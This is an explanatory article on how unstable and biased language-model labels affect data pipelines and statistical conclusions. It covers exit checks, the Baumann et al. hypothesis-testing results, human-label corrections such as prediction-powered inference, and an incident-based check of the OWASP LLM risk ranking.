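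Enforcing an output format doesn't make the extracted content the same from run to run. Guntupalli (2026), in *Deterministic Execution Frameworks for Hybrid Symbolic–Probabilistic Computational Pipelines*, extracted findings from each of six contracts three times, with an enforced format and a temperature of 0.7. All three outputs differed for every contract.

### Human review and stored labels

Disagreement between models is useful for deciding which texts people should read. Nakamura and colleagues took 20 texts from each of two studies, the 10 with the most disagreement between models and the 10 with the least, and had specialists in those subjects label them. The specialists agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time on the texts where the models agreed, and 60 per cent of the time where the models disagreed. Random guessing on a yes-or-no label would give 50 per cent agreement.

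A single reviewer can't settle disputed texts, because another specialist might well choose the other label. The review is more useful for finding gaps in the codebook. If five reports about postponed repairs are all in dispute, one new rule can settle them and similar reports later. Texts still in dispute after several revisions are better recorded as ambiguous.

Running one model repeatedly is a less dependable way to choose texts for review. Over ten runs at temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 41 per cent of the texts that people disagreed on and 11 per cent of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, so repeated runs would have missed nearly every text that people disagreed on. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did on Colombian law, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the texts on which models agree.

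Human review quickly becomes the main expense. A crowd worker costs $130 per 1,000 texts, and specialists cost more. Having one crowd worker review a tenth of the texts adds $13 per 1,000, about 40 times the cost of the three small models that selected them.

The simplest way to keep a label stable after it passes review is to store it. The pipeline saves the label with the text and the configuration version, then looks it up the next time someone needs it. Storage costs almost nothing and keeps last year's totals from changing whenever someone reruns the analysis. But storing labels also preserves mistakes and hides instability, so the company still needs fresh runs for monitoring and a rule for when to relabel old reports, such as after any change to a category definition.

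### Keeping variation out of the official record

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, build stored results into a broader design. They let a model's work vary inside a bounded region, which they call a controlled variation space, and control what leaves it:

1. Before the run, the team records the configuration and decides which properties of the result matter to later steps and what conditions the result must meet.
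2. The model works freely, but everything it produces is provisional.
3. An exit check tests the result against the conditions, which the model can't change.
4. A result that passes becomes official, and later steps start from the stored copy. A result that fails goes no further.

Two results count as equivalent if they match on the properties that matter. In the paper's example, an AI agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. Two versions with different code both pass. A third may work equally well, but it fails because it uses an unapproved software library.

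The water company could add an exit check after its extraction step. The check might require every entity to appear in the report and anything on the company's equipment list to have the type "equipment". A run that labelled the pump controller as a person would fail before the mistake reached the merging step. The company would also need a limit on retries and a way to pass the report to a person, since Mandl and colleagues argue that forcing a result encourages the model to guess.

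The design helps much less with the final category. "Software fault" and "operator error" are both permitted labels for the pump 4 report, so either would pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that another run may produce a different acceptable result, and suggest comparing several runs or adding human review when the stakes are high. They also recommend the design mainly for work that is easier to check than to produce, but checking a category is about as hard as choosing it. The proposal is conceptual, and they have not yet tested whether it makes official results more stable.

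Guntupalli goes further and takes the decision away from the model altogether. A program with 25 fixed rules searches contracts for patterns such as unlimited liability, and records each finding with the passage that triggered it. A language model then receives the findings and writes an explanation. The explanation may vary, but it can't add or change a finding.

In 20 runs on each of 15 documents, the rules gave identical findings every time, while a language model working alone produced an average of 18.3 different outputs per document. Fixed rules in ordinary code should give the same findings each time, so their error count is more informative. On 85 artificial documents, the rules raised 14 false alarms and missed 5 patterns. Guntupalli reports no comparable error counts for the language model, so the test can't show which was more accurate.

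In two employment contracts, the system missed clauses about lawyers' fees because no rule covered their wording. The drawback of this design is that someone has to anticipate every phrase that matters. A rule that matches "controller froze" would miss "the screen hung and stopped responding", which a language model would probably recognise. The water company could use rules for reports with standard wording and a model for the rest, but the rest would include many of the boundary texts.

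## When do unstable labels change a study's conclusions?

Most studies count labels and compare the counts between groups or periods. Wrong labels can distort this comparison, and the size of the distortion depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are spread evenly across them.

### Two annotators with the same accuracy

Suppose the water company wants to know whether operator errors cause a larger share of incidents at night than during the day. They actually cause 30 per cent of night incidents and 20 per cent of day incidents. On both shifts, the model correctly labels 90 per cent of the true operator errors and 90 per cent of the other reports. It therefore labels 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 34 per cent of night reports as operator error, and 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 26 per cent of day reports. The labels show a difference of 8 percentage points instead of the true 10.

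Errors that affect both groups equally shrink a difference between them, but on average they don't create one. They can still hide a real difference, because the company would need about 75% more reports to detect this one as reliably as with perfect labels.

Now suppose that operator error causes 20 per cent of incidents on both shifts. The model still labels 90 per cent of the true cases correctly. For incidents with other causes, it labels 95 per cent of day reports correctly but only 85 per cent of night reports, perhaps because night reports usually name the one operator on duty. It therefore labels 22 per cent of all day reports and 30 per cent of all night reports as operator error, a false difference of 8 points. With 1,000 reports per shift, this difference is about four standard errors, so it would easily pass a significance test, and adding reports would make it look more certain.

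If the two shifts have the same number of reports, the labels in both examples are 90 per cent accurate overall, so the company can't tell from accuracy alone which situation it is in. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, warn that even 95 per cent accuracy can allow "arbitrary bias" when the errors are related to what a study compares. When a study compares shares in two equally large groups, 5 per cent of wrong labels can change the difference by at most 10 percentage points, but many real differences are smaller than that.

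A majority vote over repeated runs removes an error only if the runs disagree about it. If each of the other night reports had an independent 15 per cent chance of a wrong label in every run, a vote over five runs would cut the error rate to about 3 per cent. But two runs would then differ on a quarter of those reports, far more than most studies found at temperature zero. The model more likely gets mostly the same reports wrong every time, and a vote keeps those errors.

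Different models make different errors, so the bias also depends on which model the researcher picks. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads patient records to find harmful side effects. If the model misses more side effects in one treatment group than in the other, the comparison of treatments is biased, and another model could bias it differently.

### 2,361 hypotheses and 18 models

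In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead researchers to a different conclusion than human labels would. They generated 13 million labels by repeating 37 annotation tasks from published social science research with 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, using five to seven prompts per task.

They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half of the groupings, such as party or the author's gender, came from the original data. The rest were based on keywords, text length or random splits.

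For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and checked whether the difference between the groups was significant at the 5 per cent level. They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

- **False positive:** only the model's labels show a significant difference.
- **Miss:** only the human labels show one.
- **Reversal:** both show one, but in opposite directions.

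| Model size (parameters) | Overall risk | False positives | Misses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–72 billion, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 31–35% | 26–30% | 32–35% | 4–6% |
| 7–8 billion | 35–37% | 29–31% | 34–37% | 6–8% |
| 3–4 billion | 38–42% | 29–31% | 38–44% | 8–10% |
| 1–2 billion | 43–50% | 26–33% | 46–59% | 9–16% |
| Random labels, for comparison | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest risk, at 31 per cent. Its error rate was 26 per cent for hypotheses without a significant difference and 36 per cent for those with one, so the risk in a particular field depends on its mix of hypotheses.

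Random labels rarely produce a false positive, because their errors are unrelated to the groups. Real models have much higher false positive rates, which suggests that their errors often differ between groups, as in the night-shift example. On one task, even labels with an F1 score of 96 per cent led to wrong conclusions 16 per cent of the time. The risk ranged from about 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for some models on political ideology.

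Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, where a few changed labels can decide the outcome. Baumann and colleagues also found that the two sets of labels gave significantly different estimates in 58 to 66 per cent of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, the estimates may have been similar but on opposite sides of the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41 per cent on average.

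### Choosing the configuration that gives the wanted result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several combinations of model and prompt and report only one. For 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did differ significantly, at least one combination failed to find the difference in 98 per cent of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68 per cent.

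With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were about 90 combinations to choose from, so some wrong results were almost certain. But with only the seven best models, Baumann and colleagues could still create a false difference in 70 per cent of cases and hide a real one in 68 per cent. They recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on one combination.

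These results cover variation between configurations and consistent model errors. The study ran the models at temperature zero and did not measure how often rerunning the same configuration changes a conclusion. It also limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning, and none of the models is current. The results for the larger models suggest that gains diminish as models get larger, but they can't show how often the models of late 2026 would lead to wrong conclusions.

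Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as correct and acknowledge that this could make the risk look too high or too low. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but more than a dozen tasks had only one label per text, so ambiguous texts may remain. The regressions on human labels also have sampling error. When the researchers allowed for this error, the overall risk stayed about the same, with more false positives and fewer misses.

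### Correcting a total with human labels

If people label a random sample of the texts, the researcher can estimate the model's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for a corrected mean. The model labels $N$ texts, and both the model and people label a further $n$. If $f$ is the model's label and $y$ the human one, each 1 for a case and 0 otherwise, then

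$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Suppose the model labels 30 per cent of 10,000 reports as operator error. In a separate random sample of 500, it gives that label to 155 reports and people give it to 120. The model therefore overstates the share by 35/500, or 7 points, and the corrected share is 23 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

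$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its labels. If the model and people disagree on 55 of the 500 reports, the three possible estimates are:

| Labels used | Share of operator errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 30% | ± 0.9 points |
| People only | 24% | ± 3.7 points |
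| Model, corrected by people | 23% | ± 3.0 points |

The interval for the model alone is narrow, but it is centred on the wrong value. The corrected interval is more than three times as wide, mostly because the human sample is small. It is still narrower than the interval from human labels alone, and people would have to label nearly 800 reports to match it without the model. But if the model disagreed with people on more than about 18 per cent of the reports, this simple correction would give a wider interval than using the human labels alone.

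Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, extends the idea to regressions:

1. The model labels every text, and experts label a random sample. The researcher must know each text's probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample.
2. The researcher divides the texts into groups. For each group, a statistical model learns from the expert labels in the other groups to predict what an expert would say. It can use the language model's label and other information about the text.
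3. The researcher replaces each label with $\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)$, where $g_i$ is the prediction and $R_i$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise.
4. The regression uses these corrected values.

Suppose experts label one report in 20 and the prediction for a report is 0.3. If no expert reads the report, its corrected value stays 0.3. If an expert reads it and labels it an operator error (a label of 1), the corrected value is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3. Over repeated random samples, these values average to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, the expert's label. The method therefore corrects totals and regressions but not individual labels, since neither 0.3 nor 14.3 makes sense as a label.

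*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that neither method requires the model's errors to follow a particular pattern, as long as the sampling probabilities are known. A convenience sample of texts is therefore not enough, and a sample of last year's reports can't be relied on to correct this year's. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that design-based supervised learning often reduced bias more than prediction-powered inference did, but its results varied more between data sets.

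Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on 500 texts that might contain misinformation. The model's labels were 78 per cent accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated from them was wrong by 9 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true share less than 1 per cent of the time. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed almost all of the bias, and the interval then contained the true share 96 per cent of the time. On a task about emotions, the bias was only 2 points before correction, and the typical error rose slightly afterwards, from 2.9 points to 3.2, because a small human sample can add more random error than the bias it removes.

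The expert labels may be wrong too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary coders label the random sample and an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use those to correct the model's. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10 to 17 per cent lower than with the expert's decisions alone. The correction can't remove bias in the expert's judgement.

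### Are 1,000 human labels enough by themselves?

Baumann and colleagues found that human labels alone often did better than any combination with a model. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10 per cent. Mixing human and model labels without a correction produced false positive rates of 30 to 38 per cent. Correcting the mixture lowered the false positive rate but raised the rate of misses by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20 per cent, which was on average the lowest of any method they tried.

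A sample of 100 labels rarely shows a significant difference of any kind, which helps explain its low false positive rate. The 1,000 labels had an advantage because no data set in the study had more than 10,000 texts. The human sample therefore made up at least a tenth of the data that defined the right answer, and sometimes over half. In a collection of a million texts, 1,000 human labels would miss many small differences that the full collection could reveal.

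A newer study, *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026), found models' labels more useful, partly because it kept more of their output. Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of every category, instead of a single label, for news sentences, online comments that might contain hate speech, and reports of protests. They then compared regressions that used all the probabilities with regressions that used only the most likely category.

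Using the probabilities gave more accurate results in only five of the nine combinations of model and data set without human labels, but in all nine after correction with human labels. The probabilities reduced the typical error by 3.4 to 20.8 per cent with a correction like prediction-powered inference, and by 0.6 to 4.1 per cent with one like design-based supervised learning. With the second correction, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6 to 12 per cent for the news and protest texts, but sometimes made no difference for the comments.

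The second method was also more accurate than the same number of human labels alone in all nine cases. This differs from Baumann and colleagues' result, but Wang and Li used newer models and measured the size of the error, not whether a result was significant. The simpler correction was slightly worse than human labels alone for comments and protests when it used only the most likely category.

For protests, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, at 3.4 to 4.1 points compared with 4.1 to 4.4 after the second correction. But a researcher can't know this in advance, because measuring the bias requires human labels. More human labels would also make the corrected estimate more accurate but wouldn't reduce the bias in the uncorrected one.

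### A security ranking and 6,639 incidents

Errors large enough to change a total can leave a ranking unchanged, because its order changes only when one count overtakes another. For example, in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked a ranking decided by expert vote against public incident records. The ranking covers the main security risks of programs built on language models and comes from a project they lead at OWASP, a software security organisation.

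Three models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 risks by vote. The share of checked labels that were correct ranged from 93 per cent for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, to 13 per cent for weaknesses in the databases that store embeddings. Lambros and Wilson used these rates and the estimated share of missed incidents to correct the incident counts. In their final ranking, the expert vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter.

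Changing the classifier did not measurably improve the ranking of incidents. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.918 with the ranking from human-checked labels, where 1 means the same order. Four other classifiers then relabelled the incidents in the test set. The reported changes in the correlation, including one for all four combined, were between −0.012 and +0.009, too small to distinguish from chance. However, three of the four were the same models that had produced the original votes, so the test was not very independent.

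The expert vote also protects the final list from labelling errors. Prompt injection is almost certain to be in the top three on the final list, although it would rank twelfth on incidents alone, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. The final list's stability is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

Disagreement mattered more in three places:

- **Overlapping categories:** A deepfake video with false political claims could count as misinformation, as weaponised AI or as a way around safety filters. The incidents put misinformation second and the experts put it thirteenth, but its count depends partly on how the models file such cases.
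- **Incidents that fit no category:** About 38 per cent of the human-checked incidents were outside the list, yet the classifier behind the ranking gave all of them a category. This inflated some counts without changing the order in the tests. The paper is inconsistent here, since it also reports that the models placed 2,394 incidents out of scope.
- **The bottom of the list:** The last four risks have overlapping ranges. Lambros and Wilson present them as a group, while the official list gives each one a position.

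One person supplied all 1,200 human labels for the ranking test and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. A second reviewer might have produced a different reference ranking.

### When to trust a total

Random changes largely cancel out in a total. If 100 of the water company's 1,000 reports are equally likely to be labeled "software fault" or "operator error", two runs differ on about 50 of them, but the number labeled "operator error" typically varies by only about 5. Likewise, the overall winner never changed in Ayyagari's first pilot.

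A total that stays the same from run to run can still be wrong. Before comparing the two shifts, the company should have people label a random sample from each. About 250 reports per shift would probably be enough to reveal a gap as large as that between 95 and 85 per cent. If the error rates are similar, a large difference between the shifts is probably real, though somewhat understated. If the error rates differ, the company needs to correct the shares. It should also check that the difference between the shifts is larger than the corrected uncertainty and appears with other reasonable prompts and models.

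Some reports may have no single correct category. For these cases, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes bounds that don't require one true label for every text. In the simplest case, if 20 per cent of reports are clearly operator errors and another 6 per cent could reasonably be labelled either way, the company can report that operator errors make up between 20 and 26 per cent.

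Individual labels can be unsafe to act on even when their total is reliable. If the company sends an inspector whenever a report is labeled "equipment failure", each missed failure matters, even if an equal number of false alarms keeps the monthly total correct.
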